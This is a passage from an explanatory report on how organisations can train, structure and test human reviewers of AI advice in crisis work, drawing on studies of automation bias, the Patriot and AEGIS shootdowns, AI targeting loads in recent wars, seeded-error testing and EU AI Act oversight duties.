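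Reviewers also need regular practice without AI, because they can't recognise a bad answer if they have forgotten how to work out the problem themselves. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. But skill alone is not enough, as the nursing students showed on cases they could handle unaided.

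There is some evidence that reliance on AI weakens skill. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which reported that repeatedly relying on AI during endoscopy can erode doctors' ability to diagnose without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Students are still learning the skill, so this result may not apply to professionals who already have it. University of York guidance recommends training clinicians in both core clinical skills and the limits of AI, but it does not show that such training works.

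To measure skill loss among its staff, an organisation should test reviewers without AI before introducing the system, then repeat the test every few months with new cases of similar difficulty. If an ambulance dispatcher used to prioritise 45 of 50 calls correctly and now manages 38, the dispatcher needs more practice without AI. No study discussed here establishes how often staff should practise this way. Such practice also prepares them to carry on if the system fails.

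Lessons on typical failures should cover the system that reviewers use. A general introduction to AI might even increase reliance, if people move along Horowitz and Kahn's curve as they learn. In a better lesson, a dispatcher sees ten real transcripts in which the software misheard a street name, and learns what the errors have in common. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, it is still an open question whether teaching people how language models fail makes them more willing to withhold judgement.

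To learn about variation, trainees can run the same prompt ten times and sort the answers by the action they recommend. They should then repeat the exercise with a question that the system answers wrongly every time, such as the route over the closed bridge. Otherwise, they may learn to trust any answer that stays the same. Trainers should choose and test the second question beforehand, since a live model may not repeat its error during training.

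Finally, reviewers should rehearse with the deadlines, interruptions and caseload of their real work. The Wharton experiment shows that a time limit can lower accuracy, but not that rehearsal restores it. Rehearsal can at least reveal which checks fit the time available. If an officer needs three minutes to open the manifest and call the port, but has only two to decide, more training will probably not solve the problem. The organisation has to shorten the check, prepare part of it in advance or give the officer more time.

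This plan rests heavily on judgement, so an organisation should test it on its own staff. If it can't train everyone at once, it can train a randomly chosen half of the reviewers first, then compare how both groups handle the same new cases. Repeating the comparison three months later, before the second group starts training, would show whether any benefit lasts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people may prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much, so trainees' opinions of the course are a poor substitute for this test.

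## Designing the human decision

An organisation has to design the decision as well as train the reviewer, because even a well-trained reviewer may not be able to stop a bad strike if approving it takes one click and refusing it takes a general's signature. The organisation must decide what the AI contributes, who reviews it, what that person sees and in what order, and what happens when time runs out. Researchers have tested only some of these choices, and the best evidence on the rest comes from organisations that got them wrong.

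### Which decisions AI may inform

Two questions do most of the sorting: whether anyone could undo the action, and what waiting would cost.

| | Waiting costs little | Waiting may cost lives |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo the action | Use the output and check samples later (a draft staff roster) | Act at once and review while the action is under way (an ambulance already on the road) |
| Nobody can undo the action | Wait until a reviewer has checked the evidence (a strike on a building) | Settle the rules beforehand and keep a way to stop (an incoming missile) |

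Review is most valuable for actions such as a strike on a building, where it can prevent an irreversible mistake and the delay does little harm. When a missile is incoming, nobody has time to examine the evidence, so people have to use their judgement earlier, by deciding where and when the defence system may fire.

Accenture, a consulting firm, sorts its own AI projects in a similar way. The person in charge of a project answers four questions about its risk, and a high rating automatically brings more oversight, according to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*.

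An organisation can also keep AI out of a decision entirely. The case for a ban is strongest when a mistake would be catastrophic and there are no past cases from which to estimate an error rate, as with a nuclear launch. The ban has to cover advice as well as the authority to act, because an AI that is barred from launching a missile could still give a false warning that persuades a leader to launch one.

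### Summary, options or recommendation

A summary leaves most of the judgement to the reviewer, but it can omit the fact that matters. A list of options shows that there is a choice, but the reviewer may not consider options that aren't on it. A recommendation is the quickest of the three to use, but reviewers will find it the hardest to ignore. It suits a case like the flood forecast, where the town has agreed on a threshold and someone has checked past forecasts against what happened.

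AI can also look for contradictions. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded because the location was wrong. Ramos thinks that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat.

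A flagged contradiction gives the reviewer something specific to check and leaves the decision open. But users will soon ignore a system that flags every small mismatch. A sensible starting point is to ask the system for summaries and contradictions, and to allow recommendations only for tasks on which its performance has been measured.

### Who reviews, and what a refusal does

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in a March 2026 video reported by DefenseScoop, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." That assurance does not specify which humans will decide, what they will know, or what will happen when one of them says no.

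The reviewer should know the subject and have permission to open the sources. Refusing should take no more effort than approving. If a refusal needs a written justification and an approval needs none, a tired officer has a reason to approve. The reviewer should also be able to answer "I can't tell", which should count as a refusal when the action is irreversible and can wait. A senior officer may need the power to overrule the reviewer, but should then approve the action under their own name.

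Referring a decision to someone more senior takes time, and senior people are fewer and further from the evidence. Authority to decide should therefore sit at the lowest level where someone has both the evidence and the time to weigh it.

### What the reviewer sees besides the output

A reviewer who sees only the AI's answer can judge little more than whether it sounds plausible. The screen can also link claims to their sources and mark passages that deserve suspicion. Marking passages is a form of deliberate friction, a design that slows people down so that they think.

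*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how researchers from MIT and Accenture tested such marks on business researchers. The experiment had 140 participants (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). Each wrote two company summaries from ChatGPT drafts and had 70 hours to submit them. One group saw plain drafts. A second saw drafts with likely errors coloured and likely omissions listed. A third saw the same marks plus another colour for text that was probably correct.

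| Draft | Omissions found | Extra time, first and second summary |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 17% | – |
| Likely errors and omissions marked | 54% | No significant difference |
| Likely correct text marked as well | 48% | 43% and 61% |

People with plain drafts also missed more false statements, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. Marking the text that was probably correct added a lot of time with no clear benefit, so a crisis screen should mark only the doubtful parts. The finding of "no significant difference" in time doesn't rule out a moderate delay, because the groups had only about 47 people each.

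People had helped to make the marks, so they were better than most real software could produce. A live tool will miss some errors, and a reviewer may read the unmarked text less carefully. The researchers left some errors unmarked to test attention, but the article doesn't report separately how many of those errors people caught.

The marks had no significant effect on participants' trust in language models or their willingness to use them. People who saw marks caught more errors but did not feel any more aware of which errors to look for. Reviewers' opinions are therefore a poor way to choose between screens. The final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to the drafts, even though participants could use as little of the draft as they liked.

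### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The West Point cadets answered before they saw any advice, but the study didn't test whether answering first helped. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of presenting advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of cases.

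Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: answering before they saw the suggestion, with the option to revise afterward; waiting 30 seconds for the suggestion; or seeing the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | All cases | When the AI was wrong |
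|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three designs that make people think first | 57% | 27% |

An explanation alone gave almost no protection against wrong advice. The three designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, and cut the share who followed that advice from 64% to 48%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people probably also followed less of the right advice. That trade-off is worthwhile when following bad advice is much worse than ignoring good advice.

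The experiment showed no significant difference between the three designs. It therefore supports making people think before they accept advice, but it doesn't show that recording a judgement works better than a pause. Recording a judgement is still useful because the organisation can later see how often the AI changed a reviewer's mind, and whether the change was for the better.

People did better against wrong advice with these designs but liked and trusted them less. The average differences in ratings were small. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 with the three designs and 3.78 with the simple ones, not a significant difference. Only the rating for complexity was significantly worse. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, mainly people who enjoy demanding thought benefited. These results come from online workers choosing food, so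 a command post would have to run its own trial.

For a two-minute decision, the reviewer can record just "board", "follow" or "let go" and the one fact that supports that judgement. This record is much less useful if the reviewer receives only ships that the system has flagged, because the flag already reveals the system's assessment. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged ships would hide that assessment but double the work.

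### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when they work from the evidence and don't know what the first decided. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of wrong recommendations. If they work independently, 16% of wrong recommendations get past both. If the second copies the first's approval half the time, 28% do.

The organisation also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. If either of two reviewers can stop the action, and each independently rejects 10% of good recommendations, together they reject 19%. That rate is tolerable for a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow, but it may be too high for an evacuation order.

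One reviewer could start from the intelligence file and the other from recent photographs, so that they don't both rely on the same faulty database. The software should show each reviewer the other's answer only after both have committed to their own.

### When time runs out

Every review needs a default outcome for when nobody decides in time. If an organisation doesn't choose one, the default will usually be whatever the software does without human input.

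Where waiting does little harm, the default should be to wait. If nobody approves a proposed strike on a building, the proposal should expire and return to the queue with updated evidence. Where waiting is the greater danger, the default should be the action that people can most easily reverse. In the levee example, the official had until 6 p.m. to decide whether to evacuate. If nobody can reach that official by 5:45, a named deputy should order the evacuation, because residents can't leave once their houses flood, and they can return if no flood comes.

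Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a minimum delay of five seconds before lethal decisions, with exceptions for incoming fire and a waiver for operational need. Five seconds gives someone a chance to press "stop" but not enough time to review the evidence.

### Continuing without the system

A reviewer is freer to reject an AI's output if the work can go on without it. If there is no other way to proceed, even a reviewer with serious doubts may feel forced to approve it.

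A dispatch centre can keep printed questions and a paper map, and practise with them. Falling back is harder for a military headquarters, which may have kept too few people to use the old methods. In 2022, 20 soldiers using Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Using the old methods, those 20 could do about 1% of the work. A fallback plan therefore has to list which decisions the staff will still make, which will wait, and who may switch the system off.

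### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS do much the same job, so comparing them shows how much these choices matter. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles, identify them and guide interceptors, and both can fire without human input if the crew selects that mode. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the two services use them.

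| | Patriot | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred control | Automatic firing, the default in Army guidance from 2002 | Human decisions |
| Who identifies a radar track | The system, in automatic mode | Several qualified sailors, who can do so even in an autonomous mode |
| Crew preparation | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment can fail |
| Best-known failure | Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003, three dead | An airliner shot down in 1988, nearly 300 dead |
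| Immediate cause | The system was wrong and people did not stop it | The system was right and people misread it |

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic fire, which later became the default. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with the system for over 35 years, recounts this history in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where mistaken identity is much more likely. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed the automatic mode because ballistic missiles moved too fast for any other. The Army came out of the war confident, then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned of the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992.

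After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made the launchers ready.

The new safeguard failed when radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. There was no missile, and the interceptor homed in on an American F-18 and destroyed it.

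That second look depended on a setting that also had another purpose. Approval should be a separate action with only one meaning, so that nobody can give it while trying to do something else.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, required them to get its specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of action, though by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

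According to the CSET brief by Kahn and colleagues, in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, so the automatic mode does not explain all of the incidents. Those crews had learned to react quickly and trust the machine.

The Navy's approach has its own risks. When USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, its crew was fighting Iranian ships and expected an attack. Having several sailors examine a track gives little protection if they share the same fear and hear each other's mistakes. A Navy training manual from 1991 tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't answer the friend-or-foe signal. If time is short, they must assume it is an enemy, which protects the ship but endangers any friendly or civilian plane with a broken transmitter.

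This comparison can't show which service's approach is safer, because it rests on a few accidents in different wars and neither source gives a rate of mistakes per engagement for both systems. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations should review their policies whenever the technology or the mission changes, which the Army failed to do when it kept its 1991 habits in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

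Hawley sets three conditions for using such systems prudently. Crews must accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it. They need expertise built on difficult cases instead of drills. And developers must change their usual practice of fixing every requirement at the start and then moving in one direction towards deployment. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, but it had not made training substantially longer.

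### A thousand targets in a day

Even a well-designed review fails if too many items arrive. The 1,000 or more targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran were ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. If $R$ reviewers are on duty throughout and $N$ targets arrive in a day, the time for each target, in minutes, is

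$$t = \frac{1{,}440 \times R}{N}$$

One reviewer would have 86 seconds per target. A team of twenty, the size of the Army team that used Maven in 2022, would have about 29 minutes per target if its members split the targets among themselves.

The second figure is generous because it assumes 20 people at their desks at every hour, which takes a staff of 60 working eight-hour shifts. A staff of 20 would have fewer than seven on duty and under 10 minutes per target. Requiring two independent reviewers would halve that time. Rejected proposals also take time. If reviewers turn down one in five, they must examine 1,250 proposals to approve 1,000, reducing the time per proposal from 29 minutes to 23.

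The review load is heavy in other cases too. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the White House's count of targets for the first 38 days. Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, according to The Cipher Brief. Vision of Humanity says Maven was built to process 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

| Load | One reviewer always on duty | 20 reviewers always on duty |
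|---|---|---|
| Iran, first day: 1,000 targets | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Iran, first 38 days: 13,000 targets | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Avengers: 12,000 assets a week | 50 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

None of these is a measured review time. Public accounts don't establish how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, or how many sites they had approved before the war. Global Security Review disputes the claim that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. The arithmetic can't settle that dispute, but it shows that a headquarters would have to support its denial by disclosing how many reviewers it had, how many proposals they received and what share they refused.

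In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. One said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). At that pace, one person could approve 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours. The system marked as many as 37,000 people, according to the Utrecht University project Intimacies of Remote Warfare.

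The Israeli military disputes this account. It says the system's data are only advisory and that analysts must examine each target independently, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) and The Conversation. Both accounts could be true, since one describes a rule and the other describes what an officer did. But according to The Conversation, a different source told Middle East Eye that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all".

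The content of the check matters as much as its length. According to +972, some of the people Lavender marked by mistake only shared a name with a Hamas member or had his old phone number. Checking that a target is male would catch almost none of these errors, however long the officer spent on it.

### Does review become a formality?

Critics of human review argue that it offers only the appearance of control and gives the organisation somebody to blame. Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, makes this case in a March 2026 opinion piece for Military Times. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It stopped so often, with such obscure error messages, that operators became used to pressing "P" to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day, and they did the same when real faults occurred. Six patients received overdoses and three died.

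The Patriot case supports the charge about blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the launcher order, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unjustified because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Checking an AI's answer often takes much less work than finding it. Software may search a million images to find one suspicious building, while a person needs only a few minutes to see whether the latest picture shows a playground. This makes human review more useful than The Cipher Brief suggested in May 2026, when it published a sharper version of the argument against it, claiming that there is little point in using the AI if a reviewer repeats its work and little point in having a reviewer who doesn't.

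The critics are right about approvals that leave no time or evidence for such a check. Adding a warning or a second click to them would repeat the mistake made with the Therac-25. The organisation should remove those approvals and have its reviewers concentrate on fewer items.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets are fixed sites that staff examined fully before the war. A reviewer now needs five minutes for each to confirm that nothing has changed, or 67 hours in all. A staff of 20 working eight-hour shifts has 160 hours, which leaves 93 hours for the other 200 targets, or 28 minutes each. If the staff divided its time equally among all 1,000, each target would get under 10 minutes. If 600 targets were new, each new target would get only about 13 minutes even with the shorter checks for fixed sites, and commanders would have to strike fewer targets or find more reviewers.

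### Does review give up speed to an adversary?

The Cipher Brief article also presents the case for speed. If one side lets machines decide and the other waits for a person, the first can act many times before the second responds. Its best evidence comes from computer security. An industry tracker, the Zero Day Clock, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That time fell to under a month in 2025 and under a day in 2026. A defender who waits two days for someone to approve a repair may be too late.

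However, a software repair is often reversible, so the defender can install it at once, keep the old version and let a person review the change afterwards. The article limits its argument to a specific class of decisions and calls lethal decisions harder because their consequences are final.

Half an hour of review before a strike on a building usually gives the enemy little advantage. Cooper said that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. If a target used to take six hours to prepare, preparing it in seconds and reviewing it for 30 minutes is still about 12 times as fast. Review delays each strike but does not necessarily reduce the number of strikes in a day. With 20 reviewers always on duty and 30 minutes per target, a headquarters could approve 960 targets a day.

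The objection is stronger for a mobile missile launcher, which may fire or drive away during those 30 minutes. Soldiers may die because their own side waited. Commanders can prepare by agreeing beforehand which areas, kinds of target and evidence would justify a shorter review. For example, a launcher in an empty desert could qualify, but not one beside a hospital. Some launchers will still escape, and an organisation that insists on review has to accept that loss openly.

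### When waiting kills

In rescue work, review can cost more lives than it saves. It is worth the delay when

$$q\,c\,L > d\,t$$

Here $q$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ is the share of those that the reviewer catches, $L$ is the harm from acting on a wrong recommendation, $d$ is the harm from each minute of delay, and $t$ is the length of the review in minutes. The formula assumes that the reviewer never rejects good advice, so it slightly overstates the benefit of review.

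Suppose software analyzing an emergency call reports that a patient's heart has stopped. In this invented example, 5% of such reports are wrong, a reviewer would catch 60% of those, and one needless dispatch in 50 leads to another patient's death. Reviewing reports before dispatch would then save 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0006 lives per call. If each minute of delay lowers the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, a two-minute review would lose about 0.1 lives per call, more than 150 times as many. The dispatcher should send the ambulance and tell the caller to start chest compressions, then check the report while the crew is driving.

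The system may raise a call's priority by itself, but a person should approve any reduction, because a caller could die if the software wrongly rates their call as not urgent. The call should keep its higher priority until the person approves the change.

Evacuation allows a more gradual approach, because many of its steps are inexpensive and reversible. As the chance of a flood rises, officials can open shelters, send buses and warn residents to pack while someone checks the forecast. This leaves less of the delay remaining when they have to decide whether to order the evacuation. But moving intensive-care patients can kill some of them, so a hospital behind the levee needs its own threshold and an earlier deadline than the surrounding area.

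## Testing the human check and assigning responsibility

A review process can seem well designed and still miss most mistakes. An organisation can't predict how well a review will work from the AI's error rate and the reviewers' skill, because people decide differently once they have seen advice. It has to test the reviewers and the AI together and compare the result with how each performs alone. It also has to decide beforehand who is responsible for mistakes that both miss.

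### Better than a person, worse than the best

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a reviewer does.

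The researchers expressed every result as a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination of person and AI did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two did better alone.

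| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

One team in the sample ran the same experiment on different tasks, and its AI was right 73% of the time on two of them. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI alone was more accurate than the two together. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but the pattern is a good reason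 to choose reviewers who can do the work without AI.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI. They covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found much the same result. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. These patterns may not be causal, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

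For the newer analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent from a different model family check more. They warn that the two model families may still make similar errors, so the figures are less reliable than a reader might expect from the number of papers.

A command post cannot tell from either average whether its own review works, because results varied enormously between experiments and few of the tasks resembled a crisis. The comparison with AI alone also matters less where law or ethics rule out full automation. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation in that position may reasonably ask only whether people perform better with AI than without it.

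### How to run the test

A seeded error is a mistake that testers plant on purpose to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose the naval staff wants to test the review of its ship-screening reports. It collects past cases in which the truth is now known and has the system write a report on each. Testers leave most of the correct reports alone and plant errors in the rest.

The best errors to plant are ones the system has made before, because errors that testers make up may be easier to spot. The planted errors should include outdated records, missing options and guilty ships that the system failed to flag, as well as invented facts. Testers should save one output for each case and show it to every reviewer of that case. Otherwise two reviewers might disagree only because the model gave them different reports.

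Each reviewer then decides some cases with the AI and others without it. The testers assign the cases at random, and no reviewer sees the same case twice. The testers score the AI's saved outputs separately for the third comparison.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Share of seeded errors caught | How much wrong advice does the review stop? |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly overruled | How much good advice does it lose? |
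| Time per case | Does the review fit the deadline? |
| Accuracy and time without AI | Does the system help these reviewers at all? |

Reviewers should name the fact that led them to reject a report. If a reviewer correctly rejects a report on a smuggler because the ship's name looks odd, the testers should record that as luck, separately from errors the reviewer actually identified.

The exercise should use the normal screen, caseload and deadlines, and continue until the decision takes effect. If it stopped when the officer pressed "reject", it would miss a fault like the one in the second Patriot shootdown, where an order to get ready caused a launcher to fire. Reviewers, unlike trainees, should learn the answers only at the end, because feedback during the test would change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

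Errors should also be about as rare as they are in real work. If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, a test with 60 errors needs 1,500 cases, or 75 for each of 20 reviewers. The staff may have to spread this work over several weeks. A shorter test with more frequent errors would take less time, but reviewers who see a mistake every few minutes will probably look harder than usual. The 60 errors should all be different. If all 20 reviewers saw the same three, the result would mostly show how easy those three were to catch.

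### When catching 75% of errors isn't enough

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of the 60 seeded errors. The catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. They also overrule 2% of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is

$$E = e(1-c) + (1-e)r$$

where $e$ is the AI's error rate, $c$ is the share of errors that reviewers catch and $r$ is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrule. This gives 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.029, so the review reduces the error rate from 4% to 2.9%.

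If the same reviewers overruled 4% of correct outputs, the final error rate would be 4.8%, which is worse than with no review. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so rejecting even a small share of them can add more errors than the review removes. The formula assumes that every error caught leads to the right decision and every needless rejection to a wrong one. If a rejected output only goes back for another look, the only harm may be delay.

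The review breaks even when $r = ec/(1-e)$. For a given catch rate, reviewers have less room for mistakes as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | Highest rate of wrongful overruling before review adds errors (75% caught) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 4% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.8% |

This arithmetic may be one reason human-AI combinations in the meta-analysis did worse than AI alone when the AI was better than the humans at the task. It also means that human review that helped last year can start to do harm after the AI is upgraded, even if the reviewers are as good as before.

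A team that concentrates on seeded errors may measure wrongful overruling imprecisely. If reviewers overrule 5 of 240 correct outputs, the rate is 2.1%, but the true rate could be between 0.9% and 4.8%. That range includes the break-even point of 3.1%, so the review might be helping or hurting. If reviewers overrule 29 of the 1,440 correct outputs in the 1,500-case test, the range narrows to between 1.4% and 2.9%, just below the break-even point. But if the true catch rate were only 63%, the break-even point would fall to 2.6%, which is within that range, so a little doubt would remain.

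The final error rate also counts every mistake as equally bad. In the example where reviewers overrule 4% of correct outputs, the review is still worthwhile if acting on a wrong output does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A decision to strike a building easily meets that condition, but a decision to send an ambulance may not, because the delay from rejecting a correct report can be as deadly as accepting a false one. The staff should therefore report the two kinds of mistake separately and never as a single accuracy score.

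### Why the override rate proves nothing

Many organisations already log how often reviewers reject the AI's output. This rate is easy to collect but nearly useless by itself. Each of these three hypothetical teams overrules 3% of outputs.

| Team | AI's error rate | What the reviewers do | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 3% | Catch every error and reject nothing else | 0% |
| Coast | 4% | Catch three-quarters of errors and reject nothing else | 1% |
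| Strait | 4% | Reject 3% of outputs at random | 6.8% |

The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching bad advice. A low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers approve everything. A high rate is also ambiguous, since reviewers who distrust the system may reject mostly good advice.

The organisation can test the human check by having someone re-examine a random sample of both approved and rejected outputs, starting from the evidence and without seeing the original decision. A sudden change in the override rate is also worth investigating. If it falls from 5% to 1% in the week that a headquarters doubles its targets, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have run out of time.

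### Planting errors in live work

Planting errors in real work without warning is risky because somebody may act on one, though it tests reviewers in conditions that an exercise can't fully reproduce, such as an ordinary night shift. Suppose a hospital plants 60 errors and reviewers miss 15, as in the example. Suppose also that a safeguard has a 99% chance of withdrawing each missed error before it affects a patient. There is still a 14% chance that at least one error gets through, which few hospitals would accept for the sake of a test (0.99 to the power of 15 is 0.86).

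Even a test error that someone withdraws in time can do harm. A dispatcher who spends a minute on a fictitious call has that much less time for real callers, who never agreed to take part. People who know that some alarms are tests may hesitate over a real one. Exercise material can also cause confusion at a national level, as it did in 1979, when data from an exercise reached the live American warning system and set off a false alarm.

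A safer method is to copy yesterday's cases into a separate system, plant the errors there and have reviewers decide them during a normal shift. The system should have no connection to dispatchers, launchers or patient records, so that nobody can die because of a missed error. Reviewers might notice that the system isn't live, so the results may somewhat overstate how well they catch errors.

Planting test errors in live work may be justifiable where the action is easy to reverse, such as a draft staff roster. The organisation should tell staff beforehand that such tests happen, though not when, and have someone outside the team approve the plan. Software should block the planted errors from taking effect, and a supervisor on duty should have a list of all of them. No one should plant errors in missile warnings, strike proposals or live emergency calls.

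The results should go first to the people who can change the screen, the staffing or the training. If managers use the results to rank and punish individuals, reviewers have a reason to protect their scores by rejecting anything doubtful, which means overruling more correct outputs.

### When to stop using the system

Before relying on an AI system, an organisation should write down the conditions under which it would suspend the system. During a crisis, the officers who depend on the system will have strong reasons to wait for more evidence before suspending it.

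Staff should stop acting on the output, without waiting for statistics, if the provider has changed the model and nobody has retested it, if the sources behind its claims are unavailable, or if a wrong output has contributed to irreversible harm and nobody knows why. They should also suspend its use if the test shows that reviewers do better without it.

Some rules for suspending the system need a numerical limit. Suppose the naval staff re-examines 200 outputs each month and expects an error rate of 4%, or about eight errors. If it suspends the system whenever it finds 15 or more, it will do so in only 1.5% of months when the error rate is as expected. If the rate has doubled to 8%, the staff will reach the limit within one month 64% of the time and within two months 87% of the time. A lower limit would catch more real problems but also cause more needless interruptions.

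The officer on duty should be able to suspend the system without asking permission. Restarting it should require a different person and a new test, because the officer who needs the system most is badly placed to judge whether it is fixed. Suspension is realistic only if staff can continue essential work without the system.

### What the rules require

Official rules on human oversight range from detailed duties to a simple statement that a person must decide. None of the rules in the table requires an organisation to measure how many AI errors its reviewers catch.

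| Rule | Must users understand error and variation? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Limitations and automation bias, yes; variation between runs only by implication |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Capabilities and limitations, yes, but only for weapon systems |
| US–China statement of 2024 | No, it only affirms human control |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to design systems the act classifies as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. The article doesn't mention that the same question can get different answers, although a supplier could hardly explain a language model's limitations without saying so. Article 15 requires suppliers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

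Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an organisation has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. But an organisation could train all its reviewers and give them full authority without knowing what share of errors they catch.

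The act's list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. The list doesn't explicitly include flood or fire forecasting. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the act's protections will cover a French emergency dispatcher but not a French military targeting officer.

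Those protections are not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as dispatch, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. From 2 August 2028, they will also apply to AI built into products that EU safety law regulates.

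The European Union also weakened the general duty in Article 4, which had required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Organisations now only have to take measures to support its development. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. For crisis work, the duty that matters is now the more specific training duty in Article 26, which won't apply for another year.

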